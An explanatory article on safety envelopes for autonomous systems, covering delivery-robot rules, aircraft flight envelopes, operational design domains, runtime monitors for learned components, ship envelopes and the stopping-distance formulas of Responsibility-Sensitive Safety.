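# Safety envelopes and operational constraints: how the risk taken by autonomous systems is limited

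## What a safety envelope is and what it promises

A safety envelope is a set of limits within which an autonomous system (a car, a drone, a ship, a robot, a software agent) may act freely. Each limit, such as a maximum speed, is called an operational constraint. When the system reaches the edge of the envelope, it must slow down, stop or hand over to a person or a simpler controller. Engineers design an envelope for a stated hazard, which they judge to be sufficiently controlled as long as the system stays within the limits. Aircraft designers have worked this way since at least the 1940s, and chemical plants run within fixed limits of temperature and pressure. Developers of self-driving vehicles adopted the idea later, largely because they had no good way to verify the learned software that does the driving.

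### Limits on a delivery robot

A pavement delivery robot is a simple example. It is a cool box on wheels that carries food at roughly walking pace, finding its way with cameras and other sensors while a remote operator watches and can take over. In *Sidewalk delivery robots*, the City of Boston says it wants companies to keep these robots off the streets between midnight and 5 a.m., during parades and road races, and in severe weather such as a snow emergency. On pavements, the robots should not go much faster than 5 miles per hour (8 km/h).

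Limits on weather, hour and public events restrict the conditions around the robot, and the operator can often check them before it sets out. For a road vehicle, the conditions it was designed for are called its operational design domain. Limits on state restrict the robot's speed and its distance from a person or a wall. A limit on actions rules out a particular manoeuvre at any speed. *Operating personal delivery device on sidewalk* in the Wisconsin Statutes (2023) allows a robot to enter a roadway only to cross at a crosswalk and requires it to obey every traffic signal, so it must wait at a red signal even when the road is empty.

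These limits depend on one another. If a robot takes half a second to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is d = vt + v²/2a, where v is speed, t is reaction time and a is braking deceleration. That is about 2.4 metres at 5 mph and 9.9 metres at 12 mph, the pavement limit that the West Virginia Legislature set in *Rules for personal delivery devices and mobile carriers*. If ice reduces braking to 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 6.1 metres to stop even at 5 mph. A rule to start braking 2.5 metres from any obstacle is therefore sound at 5 mph only on dry ground, so it depends on the ban on operating in snow.

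Such a ban is still partly a choice. The robot company Avride says its machines can work in rain and snow, according to Fox News. But Tu notes in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* that delivery robots still get stuck in snow.

### Hazard, risk and permissiveness

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, defines most of the basic vocabulary. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm includes damage to property and the environment as well as injury. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. A speed limit reduces both probability and severity. It gives people more time to step aside, and it makes a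 collision less harmful because the same robot has nearly six times as much kinetic energy at 12 mph as at 5 mph.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place, and there is always some. Risk tolerance is the willingness to accept a certain amount of it. The guide defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". Safety is then freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a robot can be safe in this sense and still hurt somebody.

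*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) shows that road vehicle standards differ in what they count as harm or loss. ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, counts only injury to people as harm. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, also counts injury to animals and damage to property and the environment. So a vehicle that shatters an empty bus shelter has caused a loss under UL 4600 but no harm under ISO 26262.

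Permissiveness is the share of truly safe behaviour that an envelope allows. The envelope must contain only situations in which the robot really is safe. Nobody knows the exact boundary of the full set of safe situations, so designers settle for a simpler, smaller region inside it. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, recommends specifying the safe region and under-approximating it to keep the check simple.

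A limit set for the worst conditions makes a robot less useful. A clearance of 6.1 metres all year round would cover both ice and dry ground, but a robot that kept to it could hardly move along a busy street in July. One remedy is to set separate limits for each situation. In the patent application *Methods and Systems for Improving Permissiveness*, Koopman (2021) divides a vehicle's operating conditions into small subsets and creates a safety envelope for each. A crude version is already in use. According to Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, the Coco 2 delivery robot can travel at up to 13 mph on streets and in bike lanes and goes much slower on pavements. The gain depends on the machine correctly identifying which situation it is in, which adds another possible source of error.

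### From flight envelopes to learned controllers

This use of "envelope" comes from aviation. Grammarphobia's *Pushing the etymology* (2009) reports that the earliest use of "flight envelope" recorded in the *Oxford English Dictionary* appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Aeronautical Society* in 1944. Even then, the envelope was limited to "probable conditions of symmetrical manoeuvring flight".

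Gratton's *Pushing the Envelope* explains how a designer draws an aircraft's envelope. The diagram has airspeed along the bottom and load factor, in multiples of gravity (g), up the side. For an ultralight aircraft, the load limits are typically +4g and −2g. The builders test the structure on the ground to 1.5 times these limits, so a 4g wing has to survive 6g. The right boundary is a top speed. The designer calculates the speed at which the wings would come off, reduces it by a safety factor to get the fastest speed for test pilots, and reduces it again for everyone else. The left boundary is the stall, where the wing no longer produces enough lift. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft that stalls at speed V in level flight stalls at V√n under a load of n g. At 4g, that is twice the ordinary stalling speed. Below this "manoeuvring speed", the wing stalls before the pilot can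 pull hard enough to break it.

All of this holds only for a stated weight. Gratton points out that if an owner flies a 250 kg aircraft at 290 kg, the 4g limit drops below 3.5g. The diagram in the handbook still shows 4g, so it is no longer correct.

Under the US airworthiness rule *Flight maneuvering envelope* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2002), an airliner must meet the strength requirements at every combination of airspeed and load factor on and within the envelope's boundary. The same envelope also helps determine the aircraft's operating limits. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, is a close equivalent for process plants. It requires employers to record safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature, pressure and flow, evaluate what happens when the process goes outside them, and write down the steps that correct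 or avoid this.

Pilots and plant operators did much to keep their systems within these limits. An autonomous vehicle has no pilot to decide that the weather is too bad, so, as Koopman and Widen argue, the definition of safety for such a vehicle has to include enforcing the limits.

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) adapts the idea to machine learning by putting a separate monitor, which contains no machine learning, next to the learned software. The monitor enforces the safety envelope and shuts the vehicle down when it detects an unsafe output or state. The monitor is responsible for all the safety requirements, so a mistake by the learned software should at worst make the vehicle drive badly or stop too often. The first unmanned vehicle to use the monitor was the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator, which had a target weight of 8.5 tonnes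 and a target speed of 80 km/h. In a mailing-list exchange, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, an engineer recalled similar arrangements on chemical reactors in the 1970s, where a process specialist identified the plant's unsafe states independently of the control team.

Engineers may be able to check a simple limit even when they cannot check the controller. They can test conventional software against written requirements and inspect its design, but learned software has training data in place of requirements, and its inner workings are mostly opaque. *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Wagner and colleagues, 2021), a patent first filed in 2016, describes a "permissive envelope" of six numbers: a minimum and a maximum each for acceleration, deceleration and the rate at which the path's curvature changes. Engineers can use ordinary means to verify the check that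 a proposed movement stays within these limits, however the learned planner arrived at its proposal. The patent allows for planners that fail in arbitrary ways, even maliciously.

Perception is harder to validate than planning. In 2018, Koopman listed ways to validate each stage of an autonomous vehicle, and he proposed run-time safety envelopes for planning but had only question marks for learned perception. Safety envelopes can themselves depend on perception, since a monitor that keeps a robot away from walls needs the walls' locations.

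Some developers use "safety envelope" more narrowly. GM Cruise's *Contextually-aware dynamic safety envelope for autonomous vehicles*, another patent, defines it as the region that a car could reach before stopping after a system failure. This region must not extend beyond, for example, the current lane.

### The conditional guarantee

A safety envelope comes with a promise that if the assumptions hold and the enforcement works, the named hazard will not occur, or will occur at no more than a stated rate. For the delivery robot, the promise might be that it will not hit an obstacle if its brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second squared, its sensors report every obstacle within 2.5 metres, the obstacle stands still, and the robot keeps to 5 mph and starts to brake within half a second of the report.

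The absolute version suits physics and geometry. Where sensors sometimes miss things, a rate is more honest. Write A for "the assumptions hold", L for "the limits are in force", H for the hazard occurring and r for the stated rate. The guarantee is P(H given A and L) ≤ r. What the public cares about, though, is the plain probability of H, and for that the most one can conclude is

P(H) ≤ r + P(not A) + P(not L).

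Suppose r is one in 100 million trips, but the brakes fall short of the assumed value on one trip in 10,000. The bound is then about one in 10,000, and r adds almost nothing to it. The true probability may be much lower, since most trips with weak brakes never require a hard stop, but the designer needs separate evidence to claim this.

A single collision refutes the absolute guarantee, because it shows that either an assumption was false or the enforcement failed, but it does not refute a guarantee stated as a rate. Koopman observes that if the safety argument allows one incident in 100 million kilometres, the developer has to look at the history of the whole fleet to see whether this was the one allowed incident or part of a trend.

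### Where risk remains

In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies drove into glass bus shelters in Chicago within three days. The GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026) includes both companies' explanations, which illustrate different gaps in a safety envelope's guarantee.

The first robot, run by Serve Robotics, went through the glass because Serve wrongly assumed that if one of the robot's three sensors or several cameras failed, the others would catch the failure. The chief executive said that all three sensors failed at once. Clear glass is a plausible cause of all three failures. The engineer Vijay Kumar explained that winter dirt makes a shelter easier to detect and that rain can wash the glass transparent again. Serve has since made its robots slow down near bus shelters, which adds a constraint to the envelope.

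In aviation, the limit called manoeuvring speed assumes that the pilot makes a single full input on one control. Many pilots believed that below this speed no movement of the controls could break the aircraft. After American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in 2001, US regulators amended the rules to make clear that repeated or combined large inputs can cause structural failure at any speed.

The second Chicago crash looks more like failed enforcement. Poor light made the glass hard to detect, but Coco Robotics also said that a remote operator had chosen to steer through the shelter. The company's stated rule is that its robots should never do this, even if the operator thinks the way is clear, but nothing in the robot prevented it. Coco responded with more training and clearer guidance, so the limit still depends on operators obeying it.

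The guarantee does not cover a hazard that nobody named, and the inequality above has no term for it. In January 2026 a Coco robot suffered a hardware failure on a railway crossing in Miami, and a train destroyed it. By a witness's account in NDTV, it had stood there for 15 minutes. US Representative Jimmy Patronis (2026) wrote to the federal accident investigators that there were no reported injuries, but that he could imagine a far more severe collision. A stationary robot satisfies any maximum speed limit, and none of the Boston, Wisconsin or West Virginia limits described above mentions trains. Robotaxis in San Francisco had the same problem on a larger scale. Some stopped to avoid a crash and got in the way of emergency crews; Koopman and Widen cite 74 incidents of interference reported by the fire department. By the usual definitions, the cars were avoiding the hazard. ISO/IEC acknowledges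 this gap in its account of the word "safe", which covers only recognised hazards.

More testing may not close this gap, because its benefit depends on how many kinds of unsafe surprise there are, and nobody can tell that beforehand. Koopman imagines a vehicle that meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles, and a test of a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each will turn up about ten times, and engineers can deal with them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each a thousand times rarer, the test will reveal about 1 percent of them, and fixing those will raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

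### Envelopes and acceptance criteria

A safety envelope limits where a system may be and what it may do, while an acceptance criterion sets how much harm is tolerable, such as no more than one injury per million deliveries. People often confuse the two. A delivery robot doing 6 mph on an empty pavement has left a 5 mph envelope without hurting anyone. A fleet that always stays inside its envelope can still injure more people than its city will tolerate, if the people who set the limits misjudged how often the robots fail to detect glass.

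The speed limits in the rules are easily mistaken for levels of safety. Boston asks for about 5 mph on pavements, Wisconsin allows 10 and West Virginia 12. None of the three gives an injury rate for its limit, so we can't tell how much harm each was prepared to accept. They may have disagreed about that, or only about braking distances or the value of quick deliveries.

The argument in Chicago left the same question open. In the CBS News story *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*, Serve said its robots had made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a serious incident, and Coco pointed to more than a million miles. Both are claims about probability. Josh Robertson, a resident who had started a petition against the robots, talked about severity, saying there could have been a child behind the glass. Slowing down near shelters changes the envelope,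 but it doesn't settle how many broken shelters or injured children would be too many.

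## Limits on where, when and in what conditions a system may operate

Limits like Boston's ban on delivery robots during snow emergencies make up a road vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from J3016, the standard in which the engineering society SAE International defines the vocabulary of driving automation. J3016 lists restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features, but allows for others.

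In *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins says that some limits come from sensing and others from driving. A camera may work poorly when bright sunlight hits it at an angle, and water or ice lengthens the stopping distance. The developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely inside its operational design domain (ODD) and detects when the conditions no longer hold. The vehicle must then hand over to a driver or reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a stop at the roadside.

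### Turning conditions into thresholds

An operational design domain (ODD) usually starts as a tree of attributes. ISO 34503, the international standard for specifying the ODDs of automated vehicles, provides a general structure. Torens, Gupta and colleagues adapted it to drones in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*. Their tree has three main branches. The environment branch covers weather, airborne particles, radio links and positioning, and light. The static entities branch includes the flight area, landing pads, trees and buildings. The dynamic entities branch covers the drone itself and any intruding aircraft. Rainfall is divided into named grades from none to cloudburst, each with its own values.

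Other lists use different categories. Hawkins describes one from the University of Waterloo with a separate branch for animals, and one by Koopman and Fratrik that includes how up to date the vehicle's data about road infrastructure are. The lists overlap a good deal, which is some reassurance, but none is guaranteed to be complete. Adding detail can also make an ODD too long to manage. Hawkins suggests starting with a coarse description and refining the attributes that turn out to affect the vehicle.

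Each attribute then needs numerical limits. In the drone example, height has a lower limit of 20 m and an upper limit of 50 m, with warning bounds at 25 m and 45 m. A program translates these into triggers in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. The flight logs recorded altitude above sea level, but the ODD's limits referred to height above the ground, so the limits of 20 m and 50 m became triggers at 200 m and 230 m. The researchers also had to match each attribute to a column of the log by hand. A mistake in the conversion or the matching would change the limit in force without changing the written ODD.

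The permitted range of one attribute can depend on another. For example, a delivery robot's safe speed depends on whether the ground is icy. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes such dependencies in its definition of an operational design domain (ODD).

Some conditions that are easy to write down are hard to measure. An ODD can exclude cobblestones, but a sensor may not be able to tell them from concrete. "Light rain" has to be defined by measurements, such as a droplet size below one value and a rainfall rate below another, and the vehicle needs instruments for both. Torens and colleagues suggest that the vehicle may have to rely on outside weather data instead. They conclude that the learned component cannot be used safely if no sensor can determine an attribute.

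An unusual road layout is even harder to handle because there is no obvious quantity to set a threshold on. A vehicle could compare the road with a stored map, but the map will be out of date if the layout is new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a new road layout as an example of how the environment changes after deployment. Developers usually measure how much the current sensor data differ from the training data instead, which detects unfamiliar conditions but not whether they are dangerous. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) finds that "ODD monitoring" refers both to monitors that check high-level conditions and to monitors that check data ranges and distributions.

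### From a sensor reading to a warning

A drone's monitor, for example, has to calculate height above the ground, because the satellite receiver measures altitude relative to a standard model of the Earth's shape. The monitor looks up the terrain height at the drone's position and subtracts it from the altitude. One sub-monitor compares the result with the height limits, while others check speed, camera angle and position. A simple rule combines the results, and a single breach is normally enough to put the drone outside its operational design domain (ODD).

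Checking attributes one at a time can miss odd combinations. For image data, one remedy is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the list of measurements from the current image, μ is their average in the training data and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together. Suppose that dark training images nearly always contain few edges. A dark image full of edges will then have a large D, even if its brightness and its number of edges are each quite ordinary. The designer has to choose a cutoff for D, and a strict one makes the learned component unavailable more often.

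A monitor that reports only actual breaches may leave no time to respond. The simplest way to forecast the time left before a breach is to divide the distance to the limit by the speed of approach. A drone climbing at 2 metres per second takes 2.5 seconds to rise from the warning bound at 45 m to the limit at 50 m. If the response takes 10 seconds, the warning has to come at 30 m, only 10 m above the lower limit. Slow responses therefore leave much less space in which the system can operate without triggering a warning.

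### The German Aerospace Center's flight tests

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested a monitor of the operational design domain (ODD) for an air taxi. A neural network searches images from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing pad, so that the air taxi does not land on anyone. For the test, DLR flew a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and used mannequins in place of people. It made 12 flights over an airfield at Cochstedt in October 2022.

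The team set the detector's limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. The aircraft's own limits were wider, so it was allowed to fly in places where the detector should not be trusted.

| Attribute | Aircraft's limits | Detector's limits | Planned values in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0–100 m | 20–50 m | 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 80 m |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s | 5 and 15 m/s |
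| Camera angle from vertical | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | 0°, 45° forward, 45° backward |

The ODD monitor had a sub-monitor for each of these attributes and one for geofences, which are virtual boundaries like those around the flight volumes that drone operators define under the SORA risk assessment method. A separate monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and edges. A software switch marked the detector's output as trustworthy only when neither monitor reported a problem.

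The researchers hand-labelled 587 images chosen at random from the 6,993 taken on the flights. Over all flights, the detector's precision, the share of its detections that were correct, was 0.74, and its recall, the share of the labelled figures that it found, was 0.51. For images taken inside the ODD, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

The limits separated good conditions from bad ones, but the tests provide little evidence about whether those limits are in the right place. The flights outside the ODD were mostly far outside it, at 80 m, at a 45° tilt or at 15 m/s. The flights inside it were all planned for 5 m/s and no more than 40 m. The ODD also permits 9 m/s at 48 m, but no flight tested conditions close to those.

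A recall of 0.87 also means the detector missed 13 percent of the figures in conditions it was supposed to handle. The detector processes up to 15 images a second, so the drone could hover and check again, but a person missed in one image may well be missed in the next because successive images look much alike.

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty sensor. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. The edge measure never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it, so a threshold between the two would have caught this blur every time. The monitor was not yet connected to the autopilot in these experiments, so the results show how well it filters images, but its effect on landings remains to be tested.

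### Learning the domain of a black box

Users of a closed system may not know what data it was trained on, as the DLR team did for its detector, and then have to find by experiment the conditions in which it works. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) did this in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, without any information about its training images. TaxiNet uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway centreline.

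The researchers ran 500 simulations with times from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., various kinds of cloud and rain, and starting positions up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30° off course. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. To make the monitor predictive, they labelled each moment by skipping 5 time steps and checking whether the aircraft met the requirement in at least 8 of the next 10. From these labels, an algorithm learned a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the conditions that ends in "alarm" or "no alarm". The researchers weighted the errors so that the tree would miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms.

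The first monitor used only the weather, the time and the starting position. It raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow confused TaxiNet. Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The researchers then trained a second monitor with information about skid marks. After the aircraft had spent 10 time steps on the marks, this monitor switched to a stand-in for manual control, which steered the aircraft back to the centre.

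This evidence consists of example runs and gives no overall rate of missed dangers or false alarms. The simulator also had the locations of the skid marks. A real aircraft would need a detailed runway map or another sensor to find them.

A learned ODD depends on how the system behaves, whereas the ODD in J3016 depends on what the system's designers intended. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) defines the learned version formally. Let σ be a sequence of observations, τ a full history of the system that would produce those observations, and φ the set of histories that meet the safety requirement. Then σ lies inside the ODD if, for every such τ and every continuation τ′ of d steps, the combined history τ·τ′ is in φ. This means that no history compatible with the observations leads to a violation within d steps. Checking every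 history is usually impossible, so a learned monitor only approximates the ODD.

Cluitmans tried a variant of the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a parked one. In simple scenes, decision trees kept violations very rare and the alarm rate stable. In more complex scenes, the trees fitted the training data too closely and raised far too many alarms. A monitor that always raises an alarm would prevent every violation, so a low violation rate means little without the alarm rate.

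Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, estimate the probability of a violation instead. Their model describes how a system moves between hidden states and gives each move a range of probabilities. If the data put the probability of a dangerous move between 0.1 and 0.3, the monitor can use 0.3. Rarely visited states keep wide ranges, so a lack of data raises the estimated risk.

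In a test with two simulated robots, a monitor that used single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while one that used probability ranges almost never did. Large models are still a serious obstacle. On a model of an aircraft landing with 10,760 states, every method gave results far from the ideal monitor's, and the computation for a model with 21,520 states did not finish within the 12-hour limit.

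### Ships and weapons

For ships, these limits also specify who has to act. Fjørtoft and Rødseth, in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, define an operational envelope as a set of pairs (s, e), where s is a state of the ship and e is an event that can occur in that state. The designer assigns each pair to the automation, to a human operator, or to a region in which the automation may or may not find a solution. Events that take the ship out of the envelope trigger a fallback, such as a full stop.

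One example is an envelope for a ship following a planned track. Its three states depend on visibility, how close the ship will pass to another vessel, and the time left until it does. If the expected passing distance drops below 1 nautical mile, a collision-avoidance routine starts. The situation may still get worse, and the operator has to be ready in time.

Fjørtoft and Rødseth express this with two quantities. The maximum response time, T_MR, runs from the alert until the operator can respond correctly. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time before the automation must start a fallback. The designer finds it by adding up the minimum durations of the states along each path to a fallback and taking the smallest total. The envelope works only if T_MR is less than T_DL. They suggest rough values for T_MR of up to 10 seconds for an operator who is watching, 2 minutes for one at a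 control centre who is busy with other tasks, and 10 minutes for a crew member who may be asleep.

Two ships 6 nautical miles apart, approaching head-on at 15 knots each, will meet in 12 minutes. An officer who needs 10 minutes to wake up and understand the situation has 2 minutes left to turn the ship, which may not be enough.

The calculation fails where the automation might or might not cope, because nobody knows in advance when it will need help. Fjørtoft and Rødseth would either give the automation a fixed time before it must call the operator or have the operator supervise from the start. They call this constrained autonomy, in which the ship does less by itself but the operator's deadline is known.

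In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed similar limits for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people. For the rest, it recommends limits on the type of target, for example only objects that are military by nature, and on the duration, area and scale of use. It would also restrict them to situations such as those where no civilians are present, and require human supervisors who can intervene.

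Limits on time and area serve a different purpose for a weapon than an ODD does for a car. A commander judges a particular attack on what is known at the time, and the limits keep that judgement from becoming outdated, since the facts can change more the longer and more widely the weapon searches. These limits are also easy to enforce with a clock and a position fix. The absence of civilians, which may be the most important condition, is much harder to measure.

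### When the domain does not match the world

The main weakness of an operational design domain (ODD) is that J3016 defines it by what a system was designed for. Including light rain in the ODD does not show that the car can drive in light rain. The DLR detector missed 13 percent of the figures while operating within its limits.

Deriving the ODD from operating data does not remove this problem. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a smooth bump αᵢ around each recorded condition, with values between 0 and 1. They combine the bumps as

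α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)),

and count a new condition x as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a chosen threshold. They tested this on data for two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true ODD was known. Over 99 percent of the test points that the method accepted really belonged to the ODD. But at the calibrated threshold it accepted only 59 percent of the points that belonged in one case and 46 percent in the other, because the recordings had never visited large parts of the domain. That is low permissiveness. More importantly, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the method shows where data are dense and not what is safe. A dangerous condition that occurs often in the recordings stays inside.

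Conditions can also change faster than the system can respond. Suppose a car travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s) enters fog with 50 m of visibility. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², it travels 12.5 m before braking and 62.5 m while braking, for a total of 75 m. Even if a monitor detects the fog at once, it cannot guarantee that the car will stop within the visible distance.

A common response is to restrict the domain while the system is running. If fog is likely, the car can slow to 72 km/h beforehand, which gives it a stopping distance of exactly 50 m. Colwell and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a vehicle should shrink its ODD when it loses a capability, so that a car with a failed sensor could continue under tighter limits. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) gives each configuration of a system its own ODD, which covers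 part of the full ODD. Koopman similarly divides operating conditions into small subsets, each with its own safety envelope.

The reply is sound but incomplete. The DLR results show how much a learned component can improve when its domain shrinks, and a slower car has more time to react, but someone has to decide which restriction fits which problem. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) gives the example of a monitor that detects weakening brakes. The monitor's output alone does not determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions.

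Subdivision also leaves less evidence for each set of conditions. For TaxiNet, Torfah and colleagues considered 16 periods of the day, 6 types of cloud, 4 levels of rain, 8 starting positions and the presence or absence of skid marks. That makes 6,144 combinations, and 500 simulations can sample only a fraction of them. A learned monitor has to group combinations and assume that those in each group behave alike.

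A system can only restrict itself according to attributes it observes. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* calls for methods to distinguish a system that has left its envelope from one whose model of the envelope is wrong. The aircraft on the skid marks had the second problem. The researchers' first monitor had no information about the marks, however finely they divided the weather, the hour and the starting position.

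## Safe distances based on assumptions about other people's behaviour

A car can stay inside its operational design domain (ODD) and still hit the car in front if that car brakes suddenly. A fixed following distance gives poor protection because the distance needed depends on both cars' speeds and how hard each one brakes. Sensors can measure the speeds, but the developer has to make an assumption about how hard the other driver will brake.

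The best-known set of such assumptions is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving systems. They give the example of a car in the middle lane of a motorway with other cars on every side. If those cars close in, nothing it does will prevent a crash, and it can avoid such situations only by staying off the road. They therefore required only that a car never cause a crash and that it be able to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They wanted a mathematical proof of this, partly because they calculated that showing it through test driving alone would take billions of miles.

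### Five rules and a proper response

RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do things that could harm others. It has five informal rules:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, even when it is yours.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid every crash that you can avoid without causing another.

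The third rule means, for example, that a green light does not entitle a car to drive into another one that is stuck in the junction.

Most of the 2017 paper turns these rules into definitions that a computer can check. A situation is dangerous for two cars if they are too close both lengthways and sideways. Cars side by side on a motorway are always too close lengthways, but they are not in danger if the sideways gap is safe. When a situation becomes dangerous, each car must make a "proper response", which depends on which of the two gaps was still safe just before. If one car is following another, the car behind must brake. If two cars side by side drift towards each other, both must stop moving sideways. Each car is allowed a short response time before it must act.

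The fifth rule applies when the other car does not respond properly. The autonomous car must then brake or swerve if it can do so without breaking its obligations to anyone else. To check whether a manoeuvre would work, it assumes that the other car will keep behaving as it is.

### The minimum following distance

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_r − v_f²/2b_f,

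or zero if this is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to a during the response time and must then brake by at least b_r. The front car brakes by at most b_f.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, if it accelerates as hard as allowed. By then its speed is v_r + aρ, and the third term is its braking distance from that speed. The formula subtracts the last term, the front car's braking distance, because the front car also moves forward while it stops.

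Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerates at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car travels 10.4 m while accelerating to 21.5 m/s, then needs another 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the minimum safe distance is about 43 m.

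The table shows how this distance changes with each assumption. The last column gives how many cars per hour one lane could carry if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly the minimum distance.

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance | Gap in time | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 m | 2.2 s | 1,500 |
| Rear car brakes by at least 6 m/s² | 24 m | 1.2 s | 2,500 |
| Rear car does not accelerate | 35 m | 1.8 s | 1,800 |
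| Response time is 1 s | 63 m | 3.1 s | 1,100 |
| Front car brakes by up to 10 m/s² | 48 m | 2.4 s | 1,400 |
| Front car's braking is unlimited | 68 m | 3.4 s | 1,000 |

For cars heading towards each other, the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. RSS assumes that the car in the wrong lane will brake harder than the one in its own lane.

### Why the car behind does not hit the car in front

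One of the two steps in the proof for a single lane shows that the formula gives enough room for a single emergency stop. It assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, so once the two have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or when both cars are stationary. If it is larger than d at the beginning, it is above zero at both moments.

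The other step extends this to a whole journey by induction. Suppose the rear car is at a safe distance. It cannot hit the front car without first entering a dangerous situation, because a gap of zero is never safe. The proper response begins as soon as the gap falls to d, and by the definition of d it cannot end in a collision. The response ends either when the gap is safe again or when the car has stopped, and a stopped car may not move off until the gap is safe. In both cases the car is at a safe distance when it drives on, so the same argument applies again. Since the car was at a safe distance when it set off, it never hits the car in front.

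Hasuo (2022) points out in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that the condition is useful because a computer can check it instantly using only present positions and speeds, yet it guarantees that a safe course of action exists from then on. A runtime monitor can therefore apply it to a learned planner without predicting where every car will go. Other researchers have since produced machine-checked versions of the proofs, for example in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023).

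In traffic, a car using RSS calculates a separate acceleration limit for each other car and keeps to the lowest. This works only because the duties RSS imposes never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car in a queue might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### Each parameter as a choice about risk

The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than b_f. Suppose the developer set b_f to 8 m/s² and the rear car keeps a distance of 43 m, but the front car brakes at 10 m/s². In the worst case, that distance is 5 m too short, and the rear car hits the front car at about 6 m/s. The outcome may well be better, because a rear car that holds a steady speed during its response time needs only 40 m and stops in time.

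A higher value of b_f covers more of these cases but makes the car keep further back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if b_f had no limit, the car would have to treat every car in front as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which defends RSS, makes the same point with a racing car. A developer who wanted to rule out every rear-end crash would have to assume that every car in front could brake as hard as the car with the best brakes on the road.

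The rear car's braking rate, b_r, is also a choice. Raising it from 4 to 6 m/s² cuts the safe distance almost by half, but the car must then brake that hard in every emergency, whatever its tyres and the road surface. Harder braking is also less comfortable for passengers and gives the driver behind less time to react.

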